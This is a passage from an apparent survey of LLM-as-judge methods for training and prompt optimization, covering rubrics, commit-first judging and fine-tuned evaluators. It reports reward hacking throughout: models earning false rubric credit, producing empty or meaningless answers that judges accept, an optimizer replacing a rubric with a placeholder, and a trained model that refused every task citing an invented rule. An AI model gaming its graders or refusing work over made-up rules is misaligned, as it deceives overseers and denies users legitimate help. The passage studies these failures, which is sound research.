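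Weights also show the judge which faults matter most. Without them, it can rank faults in the wrong order. In one of Wahi's cases, a contract clause contained both an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon, and the judge failed a model for flagging the term instead of the semicolon.

Narrow items reduce noise because they leave less to interpret and their errors partly cancel out. Suppose a judge gets each yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, at random. The error in a single pass-or-fail verdict then has a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging ten equally weighted items reduces this to 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. As with a panel of judges, the gain is smaller if the errors are correlated. This can happen when the judge fills in the whole checklist in one call and one good impression influences all ten verdicts.

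In the 2025 checklist study, a judge asked for an overall score gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and an incoherent mix of languages. When asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, the same model gave the correct translation 95 and the incoherent text 0. The study averaged 25 scores from the judge for each checklist item and used code to check whatever it could. Scoring each item five times kept much of the benefit in less than half the time, but the gains were less consistent on one benchmark.

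### Results from training

The main comparisons all come from studies that train a model's weights. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different kinds of reward and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which a language model grades responses against physicians' checklists.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
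| The same rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Checklist written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Physicians' own checklist | 34.8% |

Turning the reference answer into a checklist worked better than giving the judge the reference itself. In these runs, the judge read the checklist and then gave one rating, which worked better overall than adding up weighted item scores. In the main experiments, checklists written for each question worked better than one fixed list of general criteria. Checklists also helped judges of every size prefer a practitioner-approved answer to an altered one, and they helped small judges most.

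GPT-4o-mini was the judge both during training and in the main evaluations, so some of the gain on HealthBench could come from overfitting to that judge. The same training raised accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by up to a relative 7%, and measuring that gain doesn't require a judge.

The checklist study isolates the effect of the checklist better because it used the same starting model and the same judge with and without a checklist. On FollowBench, which measures how often a model satisfies every constraint in an instruction, the starting model scored 71.4%. Training on the judge's overall ratings lowered the score to 70.3%, while training on checklists raised it to 75.3%. Training on checklists without the code checks still raised it to 73.8%.

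Choosing a scorer by its agreement with labelled preferences would have favoured a specialized reward model over checklist scores. On a fixed set of difficult chat comparisons, the reward model agreed with the labels 89.9% of the time and the checklist scores 80.7%, but training on the reward model lowered the FollowBench result to 69.5%.

### A rubric is also a list of what to imitate

A more precise rubric gives a search a more precise description of what to produce. This is harmless, as with DSPy's haiku prompt, only if the criteria are complete and the judge applies them correctly. A separate checklist for each question is harder to copy into one prompt, but checklists tend to share stock items such as "well organized", and one instruction can satisfy such an item in every checklist that includes it.

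One way to exploit a rubric is to meet its items in letter only. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked the items that a model newly got credit for as training went on, and counted how many of them three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge it stayed between 15% and 28%. The 53,447 false credits fell into three groups, illustrated here with the shop's checklist:

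| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of an item | 36.0% | The item asks for the guarantee and how to claim, and the reply only mentions the guarantee |
| Credit for something unsaid | 34.6% | The judge takes "contact us if there is a problem" as a mention of the guarantee |
| Credit for the right topic | 29.4% | The reply refers to "our returns policy" but not to the 14-day limit |

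The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound items should prevent many of the first kind of error.

A judge can also misread a criterion and reward the mistake. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran repeated best-of-N selection on small programming tasks, seeding each round with the two best programs from the previous one. Half the score came from tests visible to the search, and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which was given explicit evaluation steps and a rubric. On a task about merging intervals that touch, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in the other scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. The winning program also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch, and the judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks.

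A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse replies, because the rubric leaves things out. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The rubric-free verdicts also come from language models, but length bias probably doesn't explain them, because such judges usually favour longer answers and here they preferred the shorter ones.

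### Extra items and revised rubrics

Checklist writers can add an item for each exploit, but only after somebody notices it. In early runs of the checklist study, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, asking whether the response addressed the request directly and without padding.

Negative rubric items name faults to avoid before anyone has seen them. Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from theirs, which they call Pitfall items. The trained model scored 37.2% both with and without them. They suggest that a language model struggles to guess which faults will matter. A specific, known fault is easier to target. For example, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalize spurious reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check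 of the final answer would miss.

A negative item also needs enough weight. In the shop's checklist, the reply with the invented procedure loses 0.9 for its false promise but gains 1.0 from two items that the honest reply misses, so it ranks higher. Weighting the false promise above 1.0 would reverse the ranking. Subtracting points for the fault instead of giving points for avoiding it only changes the scale, unless a score reaches the minimum of zero.

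Other systems revise the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) searches adversarially for defects and repairs them before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) changes criteria and weights during training in response to the model's errors, while preserving the initial rubric's requirements. Preserving them matters because one of Wahi's optimizers replaced a whole rubric with a placeholder and got a better score. A prompt search must also rescore the leading prompt after every rubric revision, as it must after a change of judge.

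### Hiding the rubric, or part of it

A search can learn a rubric that is hidden from it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model never saw the rubric during training, but its answers came to resemble those it wrote when the rubric was in its prompt. This resemblance correlated positively with the stronger judges' scores, at 0.91 to 0.97. In training with the weak judge, the resemblance stopped growing partway through while that judge's scores kept rising, apparently because the model was no longer learning the rubric but was still learning the judge's mistakes.

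This is a reason to show the optimizer any requirement the shop really has. Lumer and colleagues found that comments on each criterion helped their search, which also supports this. But none of these experiments compared the same prompt search with the rubric shown and with it hidden.

A middle course is to hold back part of the checklist. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random selection of items from the score at each step of weight training. All the responses to a question faced the same remaining items, so their scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini judged during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently scored answers to other questions. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, Sonnet's scores were:

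| Items dropped at each step | Medical: best score | Medical: late average | Science: best score | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping items slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points more than the best late average, although finding the peak requires a second judge. Each setting was run only once. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the items did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover what matters. A method that gave more weight to the items that best separated the responses also did worse than no change, at 27.0%.

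Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If "friendly", "polite" and "warm" are separate items and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. In the other rounds, at least one still rewards the same stock phrases. Treating them as a block removes all three half the time. Yang and colleagues got better results that way in both subjects and at every model size.

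A prompt search could easily copy this method, since the judge can grade the full checklist in one call and the loop can ignore some of the verdicts. The loop would also have to withhold comments on the ignored items from the optimizer. But Yang and colleagues redrew the items hundreds of times, and a search with ten rounds would redraw them only ten times, so a prompt could win a round because the items it does poorly on happened to be left out.

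With so few rounds, the shop might do better to keep a fifth of the items out of the search and score them only at the end. If the score rises on the visible items but not on the hidden ones, the prompt has probably overfitted to the visible items. The hidden items should cover different qualities from the visible ones, because the score on a reworded copy would rise along with the score on the original. Even if both scores rise, the judge may be giving false credit on both, since it also grades the hidden items.

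## Making the judge answer before it reads the candidate

A reference answer gives the judge something to check a reply against, but someone has to write it. When a question has a single right answer, the judge can write the reference itself by answering the question. Suppose a customer bought headphones on 3 March and asks for the last day she can return them. Under the 14-day limit, the answer is 17 March. The task model replies with 20 March and a neat explanation about delivery time.

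A judge that only rates this reply may accept its explanation. A judge told to work out the date itself still sees "20 March" while calculating and may reason its way to that date. Commit-first judging requires the judge to write down its own date before any comparison and to pass the reply only if the two dates match, so a judge that has written 17 March must reject 20 March.

### Solving the problem with the answer in view

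Zhou compared these procedures on answers to 128 of the mathematics questions. The answers came from the Qwen model that had learned to satisfy its own judgments, and the judge was Qwen3-4B throughout.

| Procedure | What the judge does | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the shown answer | Rates how correct the answer is | 0.89 |
| Solving with the answer in view | Has instructions to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain | 0.719 |
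| Commit-first judging | Writes "My answer: ..." before comparing, and accepts only a match | 0.012 |

About 90 of the 128 answers were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly 64 wrong answers when instructed to solve the problem, and one under commit-first judging. The plain-scoring prompt also told the judge to solve the problem independently, so the instruction alone helps little.

The commit-first judge had the candidate in its prompt while it wrote its own answer, but that answer was still right 97% of the time. A stricter version, blind solving, hides the candidate until the judge has answered. On all 1,319 test questions, blind solving accepted about 1% of the wrong answers, both before and after training, and 97% of the correct ones. Commit-first judging also worked with a Llama judge, which accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

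*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had tested a looser version on answers that no search had optimized. Its ordinary judges were also told to solve each question, but with the candidate answer in view. The other judges answered the question separately first, then received their own answer as a reference, which they could still overrule.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the alternative helped judges catch wrong answers to questions they could solve themselves. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed and false detections, rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. On questions the judges got wrong, they did worse than before. The method improved overall performance once a judge could correctly answer more than half of the questions, a threshold that Lin and colleagues expect to differ between datasets.

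### How many wrong answers can get through

Let c be the correct answer, a the candidate's answer and s the answer the judge has committed to. The judge accepts only if s = a. If the candidate is wrong, a differs from c, so accepting it means that s differs from c too. The judge can't accept a wrong answer without having made the same mistake:

false-positive rate = P(s = a, given a ≠ c) ≤ P(s ≠ c, given a ≠ c)

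The right-hand side is the judge's error rate on the questions that the candidate gets wrong. Zhou calls this the independence bound. Independence matters because the developer measures the judge's error rate without showing it a candidate. A judge that reads a persuasive wrong answer first may make more mistakes than it does alone, and the measured rate would then be too low.

Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The measured rate is 1.2%, because the judge accepts a wrong answer only when its own mistake matches the candidate's, and about one in six of its mistakes did. On yes-or-no questions every mistake would match, since there is only one wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models that Kim and colleagues studied picked the same wrong option 42% to 60% of the time when both were wrong, which would give a rate of 3% to 4%.

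The bound can also help detect judges that only appear to solve the problem. The judge told to solve the problem had a rate of 0.719, ten times the ceiling, so it can't have solved the problem independently and then compared its solution with the candidate. Zhou calculates that if the judge did solve and compare as instructed, at least 1.2 bits of information about the candidate leaked into its "own" solution.

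A judge with a low overall error rate can still have a high ceiling. In this experiment the task model got 80% of the questions wrong, so the judge's overall accuracy was a fair guide to its accuracy on those questions. Another task model might get only 10% wrong, with a judge that gets 7% wrong. If the same questions are hard for both, the judge could be wrong on 70% of the questions the task model misses, and the ceiling rises from 0.07 to 0.70. Even then, accepted errors can't exceed 7% of all answers, so the pass rate can't overstate accuracy by more than seven points.

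When the judge answers a question incorrectly, it rejects every correct candidate, so a search that follows its verdicts moves toward wrong answers on that question.

### Commit-first judging as the reward

Zhou then repeated the weight training with blind solving as the reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could be as high as 1%. With plain scoring as the reward, the rate had risen from 65% to 89%. The new reward prevented these false gains, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

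The result held when Gemma-3-12B was the model in training and Qwen3-4B solved the problems blind, with no inflation in any of the three runs. Three runs are weak evidence by themselves, since two of five Gemma runs also showed no inflation under ordinary self-judging. The false-positive rate of about 0.5% is better evidence. Some of the improvement may come from extra room to reason, because the blind solver could write 2,048 tokens and the ordinary Gemma judge only 256.

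Programs are harder to match than numbers because two correct programs can differ in every line. In the best-of-N test on coding problems, Zhou had the judge commit to a sketch of an algorithm before scoring. In a control, the judge committed to a complete program instead. The figures are the judge's pass rate for the selected programs minus the share that passed the unit tests.

| Judge | Ordinary scoring | Sketch first | Complete program first |
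|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.308 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.225 | 0.197 |

The smallest judge did worse after committing to an answer because most of its own solutions were wrong. The larger judges still overrated the selected programs. The bound doesn't prevent this because they can misjudge whether a program agrees with a sketch.

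### What evaluation software ships with

Many developers start from the ready-made judge prompts in evaluation frameworks. Gozel examined 27 default configurations from eight frameworks, including DeepEval, Ragas, LangChain and MLflow. Three cover subjective tasks, where the judge has no single answer to commit to. None of the other 24 uses commit-first judging.

Nine of the 24 prompts tell the judge to work through the problem when it can already see the candidate, the same instruction that left Zhou's judge at 0.719. All nine derive from one prompt, as shown by a typing error that developers copied along with it.

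Failing to have the judge answer first matters less in the thirteen configurations that give it a reference answer, because a correct reference can replace a correct answer by the judge. Gozel objects that the judge still delivers the only verdict and can misapply the reference. The audit covers default configurations, so it can't show what developers run after adapting them.

### Four coding tasks

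The same study included the best-of-N search in which Claude Opus 4.8 praised a faulty interval-merging program. Gozel ran the search on four small Python tasks, twice with the judge as shipped in DeepEval and again with a judge that solved each task once before scoring began. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs in twelve rounds of eight. A program fooled the evaluation if it scored at least 0.8 but failed tests hidden from the search.

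| Task | Fooled the shipped judge | Fooled the commit-first judge | Opus's own solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | 1 of 3 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | 0 of 3 |

The other two tasks showed no gap under either judge, because Sonnet wrote correct programs from the first round and left nothing to exploit.

On the interval task, the judge committed to a correct program, and both commit-first runs ended with fully correct programs. The duration task required a program that turns text into a length of time. The judge's own program accepted malformed text that it should have rejected. With the shipped judge, both runs recovered by the last round and produced correct programs. With the commit-first judge, one run ended at 96% on the hidden tests. The other ended at 67%, the same score as the judge's own program,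 even though its evaluation score was 0.99.

This probably happened because the judge committed to a wrong answer, which put correct programs at a disadvantage. A program that properly rejects malformed text disagrees with the judge's version, so the search may drop it. The shipped judge also overrated faulty programs, but it had no fixed wrong answer to steer the search away from correct ones.

A pass-or-fail version of the shipped judge didn't prevent the problem on the interval task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller judge, did much better there. Only 4 of 96 programs fooled it in the shipped configuration, and it solved the task in all three of its own attempts.

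The study is small. It used one generator and judges from one company, and it found a gap on only two tasks. Only one run settled on the judge's score. Gozel's rule for admitting tasks would have excluded all four tasks, and the paper reports the rule as a design error. Two of the hidden checks tested for things the task descriptions never mention, although removing them changes none of the counts.

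Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in finding faults in them. The programs, scores and hidden tests are public, so others can check the counts, but the search code and prompts are not public.

### Testing the judge in advance

The last column of the table shows the advance test that Gozel proposes. Before the search starts, the judge solves each task several times, and code checks its solutions against tests the judge never sees. If the judge can't solve a task, its commitment there is likely to mislead the search. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku. Price did not predict the result, since Haiku beat Opus on intervals and neither could read durations.

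The test predicted the failure on durations better than the success on intervals. If Opus solves the interval task one time in three, it would commit to a correct program in both of two runs only about 11% of the time. Luck may have helped, though three attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A safer check is to save the answer the judge will use and run the hidden tests on that answer.

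Neither study used a prompt optimizer, but the procedure would suit one when the practice questions have definite answers. The judge could solve each of the shop's 50 date questions once, and code could compare the stored dates with the replies from every prompt and round. If the search produced 1,000 replies, the judge would solve 50 questions instead of grading all 1,000 replies.

If a stored answer is wrong, the judge would reward the same error in every round. For example, if the judge wrongly counts the 14 days from delivery, the optimizer could write that into the prompt as a rule, and customers with other dates would get wrong answers too. Something similar happened in Wahi's contract work, where a wrong label led the optimizer to delete the tax rules. There are few stored answers, so an employee could read them all before the search begins.

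### Writing with no single answer

Commit-first judging doesn't work for most letters, essays and stories. If the judge writes its own apology to a customer, a better apology will not match it. Zhou says the method needs a final answer that code can match exactly, and leaves open-ended outputs to future work. Lin and colleagues did include creative writing, but their judges committed to a verdict on which of two texts was better and then checked another model's verdict on the same pair, so there was an answer that could match.

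The closest substitute is for the judge to write its own checklist before it reads the reply. If it has the returns manual, it could then reject "individual review" without writing the ideal letter.

A judge that writes its criteria before reading the candidate can still write poor ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested judges on RubricBench, a set of response pairs chosen to be hard to tell apart. One judge model was 55.2% accurate without a rubric, 59.0% with a rubric it wrote from the prompt alone, and 83.1% with a rubric written by people. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with its own rubric than with none.

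Sun and colleagues nearly closed the gap with better criteria. They gave a model more than 36,000 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, and had it name what set the two apart. A small network then learned which criteria suit which prompts, and it picks six for each new prompt before the judge sees any response. With these criteria, the judge's accuracy rose to 82.8%. The responses were fixed, so the result doesn't show how well the criteria work when a search optimizes against them.

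*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attacked rubrics written without seeing an answer. It used 150 questions that call for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. Eleven models each wrote a rubric for every question, using only the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer to score as high as possible, honest or not. An attack succeeded if the answer scored at least as high as an honest one while making claims that the documents rule out. The success rate ranged from 8% to 26%, depending on which model wrote the rubrics.

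One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents contained no prevention trials. The rubric wrongly took the lack of trials to mean a probability of zero, so "0.0%" earned full marks on that criterion. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents give no such probability, scored 36. As in the duration task, the rubric was wrong before the search began. On 45 of the harder questions, the attacker never exploited rubrics that correctly stated what the documents allow.

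The success rates depend heavily on the setup of the model that checks the attacks for violations. For one set of rubrics and answers on those 45 questions, changing only that setup moved the rate from 33% to as high as 76%. The benchmark also supplies documents that establish what an honest answer may claim. The shop has such a document for its return rules, but not for whether an apology sounds sincere.

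## Choosing the judge: fine-tuned evaluators and prompted frontier models

Order swapping, length control and checklists all leave the judge model unchanged. A developer who is free to choose the model can either prompt a large general-purpose one, as most of the loops described so far do, or use a fine-tuned evaluator, which is usually a smaller model trained on examples of judging.

### How evaluators learn to judge

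Early evaluators such as Prometheus and JudgeLM, both from 2023, were open models trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts and explanations. *Prometheus 2* (2024) trained one model to score single outputs and another to compare pairs, then merged their weights into an evaluator that does both.

Some newer evaluators also learn to reason before they score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a series of judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters:

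1. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 outputs from 0 to 9. The study treats its scores as correct, both for training and for testing.
2. The plain judges learned to give the score straight away.
3. The reasoning judges learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its score.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the reasoning judges for getting close to the correct score.

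The reward in the last step was

reward = 1 − (judge's score − correct score)² / 81

A judge loses about 0.01 when its score is off by one point and 0.11 when it is off by three, and it gets −1 for an unreadable verdict. In practice, this step mostly taught the judge formatting, which cut the share of malformed verdicts from 5–10% to under 1%.

Fine-tuning raised the plain 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.42 to 0.88. Agreement was also higher with longer reasoning. Judges built on the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.80, 0.86 and 0.89 when they wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before the score. But the test outputs came from the same collection as the training outputs, so these figures don't show how the judges would do on other material, or whether people would agree with their scores.

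Ordinary training examples rarely include the strange outputs that an optimizer can find. For example, some judges accept a stock opening phrase with no solution after it as a correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trained judges to reject such answers. It drew 20,000 questions from a training set of 160,000 examples, had GPT-4o-mini write only the opening of a step-by-step answer to each, and added these openings to the training set, labelled as wrong. Two models trained on the combined 180,000 examples accepted almost none of the empty answers in tests on five benchmarks.

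*HARVE* (2026) measures this kind of weakness separately from accuracy. Its test set pairs each of 1,203 good answers with a counterpart that uses one of 13 known tricks, and eight reward models failed badly on particular tricks. The paper's remedy is to edit the reward model's last layer, which turns activations into a score, so that features linked to the tricks count for less. This requires no retraining, but it works only if the developer has the judge's weights.

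### Accuracy, transfer, cost and updates

On a narrow task, a small fine-tuned evaluator can be more accurate than a larger prompted model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared judges that decide whether an answer to a math problem is equivalent to the reference answer. Of the correct answers that simple matching rules had rejected, a fine-tuned judge with 1.5 billion parameters recognized 86%, while a prompted Qwen model with 7 billion recognized 51%. The fine-tuned judge was also right more often when it accepted an answer.

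A judge fitted to a small sample tends to do worse on new cases, even if only its prompt has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* tuned a code judge's prompt on 15 code directories, where the judge matched the human labels exactly in 80% of cases. With the same prompt, it matched them in 51.9% of cases on the full suite of 54 repositories. If the 15 were part of the suite and each counted once, the judge agreed with people on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. An evaluator trained on the shop's returns questions could do similarly badly on questions about repairs.

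Training an evaluator also takes a lot of compute up front. The reinforcement-learning step alone took Liu and colleagues 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours per judge. Running a reasoning judge during the experiments took 32 GPUs, as many as they used to train the model it was judging. That much compute may be worthwhile for a long training run that needs millions of verdicts. The shop's search needs about a thousand, so calls to a hosted model would almost certainly be cheaper.

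A hosted model can change, however. For one benchmark, Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 as the judge because its clearer version numbers made the results more reproducible. An audit in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) suggests how much a new version can matter. With the same prompt and settings, Qwen3.6-35B accepted one nearly empty answer on 85% of 471 mathematics problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 empty or manipulative answers on at most 1.5%. The two models also differ in size, and here the later one was safer, but an update could also open a new loophole halfway through a search. Storing an open model's weights prevents such changes, whether or not the model is fine-tuned.

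### The more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

Suppose the shop tests two judges on 1,000 old replies that its employees have labelled. Of these, 700 are good, 290 have ordinary faults and 10 falsely promise "individual review". Judge X accepts 95% of the good replies, 10% of those with ordinary faults and all 10 with false promises. Judge Y accepts 80% of the good replies, 20% of those with ordinary faults and one of the 10 with false promises.

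The search then finds two prompts. Under the improved prompt, 90% of the replies are good and the rest have ordinary faults. Under the other, every reply contains a promise of "individual review".

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the old replies | 92.6% | 80.1% |
| Pass rate of the improved prompt | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Pass rate of the prompt with the false promise | 100% | 10.0% |
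| Good replies under the prompt the search keeps | 0% | 90% |

The error that ruins the search with Judge X cost it a single point of accuracy in the test.

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, using a judge to rule on answers that the matching rules had rejected. One run used a small prompted model as the judge, and another used the same small model after fine-tuning on examples of verification. Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 training steps, the model being trained began to exploit the fine-tuned judge by producing lone symbols and meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The best average score on mathematics tests was 55.6 with the fine-tuned judge, 57.3 with the prompted one, and 55.0 with the rules alone.

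Fine-tuning doesn't always create such a weakness. Another fine-tuned judge, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without any reasoning, and it accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of six main types of attack. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its average score stayed within 0.004 of the score from GPT-4o, which served as a check. They suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate. Larger prompted models were usually harder to fool, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0% of the attacks on average, while the general model of the same size accepted 1.2%. In Gozel's interval task, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted gaming much better than Opus 4.8.

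Liu and colleagues trained models on open-ended tasks, where the judge has no reference answer to match, and their results at first seem to favour reasoning judges. Every model trained against a plain judge ended with near-perfect scores from that judge and poor scores from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored well with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on the fixed test would not have predicted this, since it was slightly higher for the plain 14-billion-parameter judge (0.88) than for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (0.86). Adding rubrics raised the plain judge's agreement to 0.90, but the model in training still exploited it. Training against an untuned Qwen3 model as a reasoning judge produced very little improvement.

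The good scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they had trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In every output, the model refused the task, cited an invented rule against it and praised the refusal. gpt-oss-120b kept giving such outputs high marks even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about the pattern. GPT-4.1 also rewarded the pattern. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares models with a fixed baseline, it gave the trained Llama model a score of 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

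The reasoning judges had probably inherited gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained a judge on the scores alone, its agreement was almost the same (0.851 versus 0.859), but models trained against it no longer got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. A developer who uses a large model to train an evaluator therefore shouldn't check the result with the same model.

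### Predicting which error a search will exploit

A judge's error can affect a search only if the search produces outputs that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates involved and call the result exposure:

exposure = share of outputs with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

The training runs produced 256 answers per step. If 0.3% of answers have a flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time, about 0.7 answers with that flaw are rewarded per step. If 4% have a different flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time, about six are rewarded per step, so the model should learn the second flaw first.

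To test this, Lyu and colleagues taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer at different rates, then trained it with reinforcement learning against seven judges. The model exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in six of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in two.

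The judges' accuracy did not predict exploitation. Lyu and colleagues also repeated the comparison from Huang and colleagues' study on hard problems. The model exploited the fine-tuned judge (accuracy 0.979) in all three runs and the prompted judge (accuracy 0.933) in one of three.

Blocking the main exploit with a fixed rule delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, and the model then exploited something else. The shop could expect the same if it only banned the words "individual review".

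Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Without planting, the model exploited nothing in 300 steps. Exploitation also happened only on hard problems, where honest answers seldom earned a reward. The rarity of a flaw protects less against a prompt optimizer, which can spread it to every reply by adding one instruction. To estimate that risk, a developer would have to look at replies under many candidate prompts, not just the first.

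### Twelve pairs of model and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the judge's ability or the gap in ability between the judge and the model determines how far the model can exploit the judge. He used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. The judges were prompted models with fixed weights, which saw each solution but no reference answer. Seven judges scored the smaller model and five scored the larger, making 12 judge-model pairs.

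Wang measured each judge's discrimination before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The depth of exploitation is the share of the judge's remaining resistance that training removed:

depth = (final false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

The results for the smaller model were:

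| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 |

Over all 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC tended to have shallower exploitation, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had exploitation depths ranging from 0.37 to 0.85, even though their starting AUCs were within 0.06 of each other.

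The models in training learned little mathematics. No pair improved average accuracy on new problems by more than 0.04 at any point. When exact answers replaced the judge, the larger model gained 0.054, but the smaller one made no clear gain, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

The judge fooled least, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, came from the same family as the models in training. This may surprise developers who chose an unrelated judge to avoid self-preference. But Wang trained only Qwen2.5 models, so the design can't separate the effect of being related from that of the judge's better discrimination. Being related clearly wasn't enough, since the smallest Qwen2.5 judge ended up accepting nearly everything.

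The design also can't fully separate the judge's ability from its lead over the model. One comparison counts against the idea that a bigger lead protects the judge. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion judge had over the larger model, yet training with the 3-billion judge reached the same depth of exploitation 2.6 times sooner. With only 12 pairs, which share judges and models, and two to four runs of each, Wang doesn't claim to have settled the question. He also limits the finding about AUC to prompted judges, because Huang and colleagues found a fine-tuned judge that was both more accurate and easier to exploit.

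Most of the exploits Wang describes were fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic error, so training on empty answers would probably not have stopped them. Wang cites *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), in which a hardened judge did prevent exploitation during reinforcement learning, but those exploits were short strings.

### Screening a judge before the search

The evidence closest to prompt optimization comes from *Competence, Not Accuracy* by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026). Their optimizer, SkillOpt, rewrites a document of instructions for a model with fixed weights, and a gate decides whether to keep each new version. The gate normally compares the model's answers with the correct ones. Chen and colleagues asked when a judge without the correct answers could replace this gate.

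Their screen starts with an ordinary run in which correct answers control the gate. The judge scores every answer, but its scores don't affect the run. The developer then calculates the within-question AUC, which is how often the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question, counting ties as half.

Comparing answers to different questions would inflate the judge's AUC. Suppose an easy question has nine right answers and one wrong, and a hard question has one right and nine wrong. A judge that gives every answer to the easy question a 9 and every answer to the hard one a 5, without reading any of them, gets an overall AUC of 0.90 but a within-question AUC of 0.5. Comparing only answers to the same question lowered Claude Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from 0.855 to 0.735.

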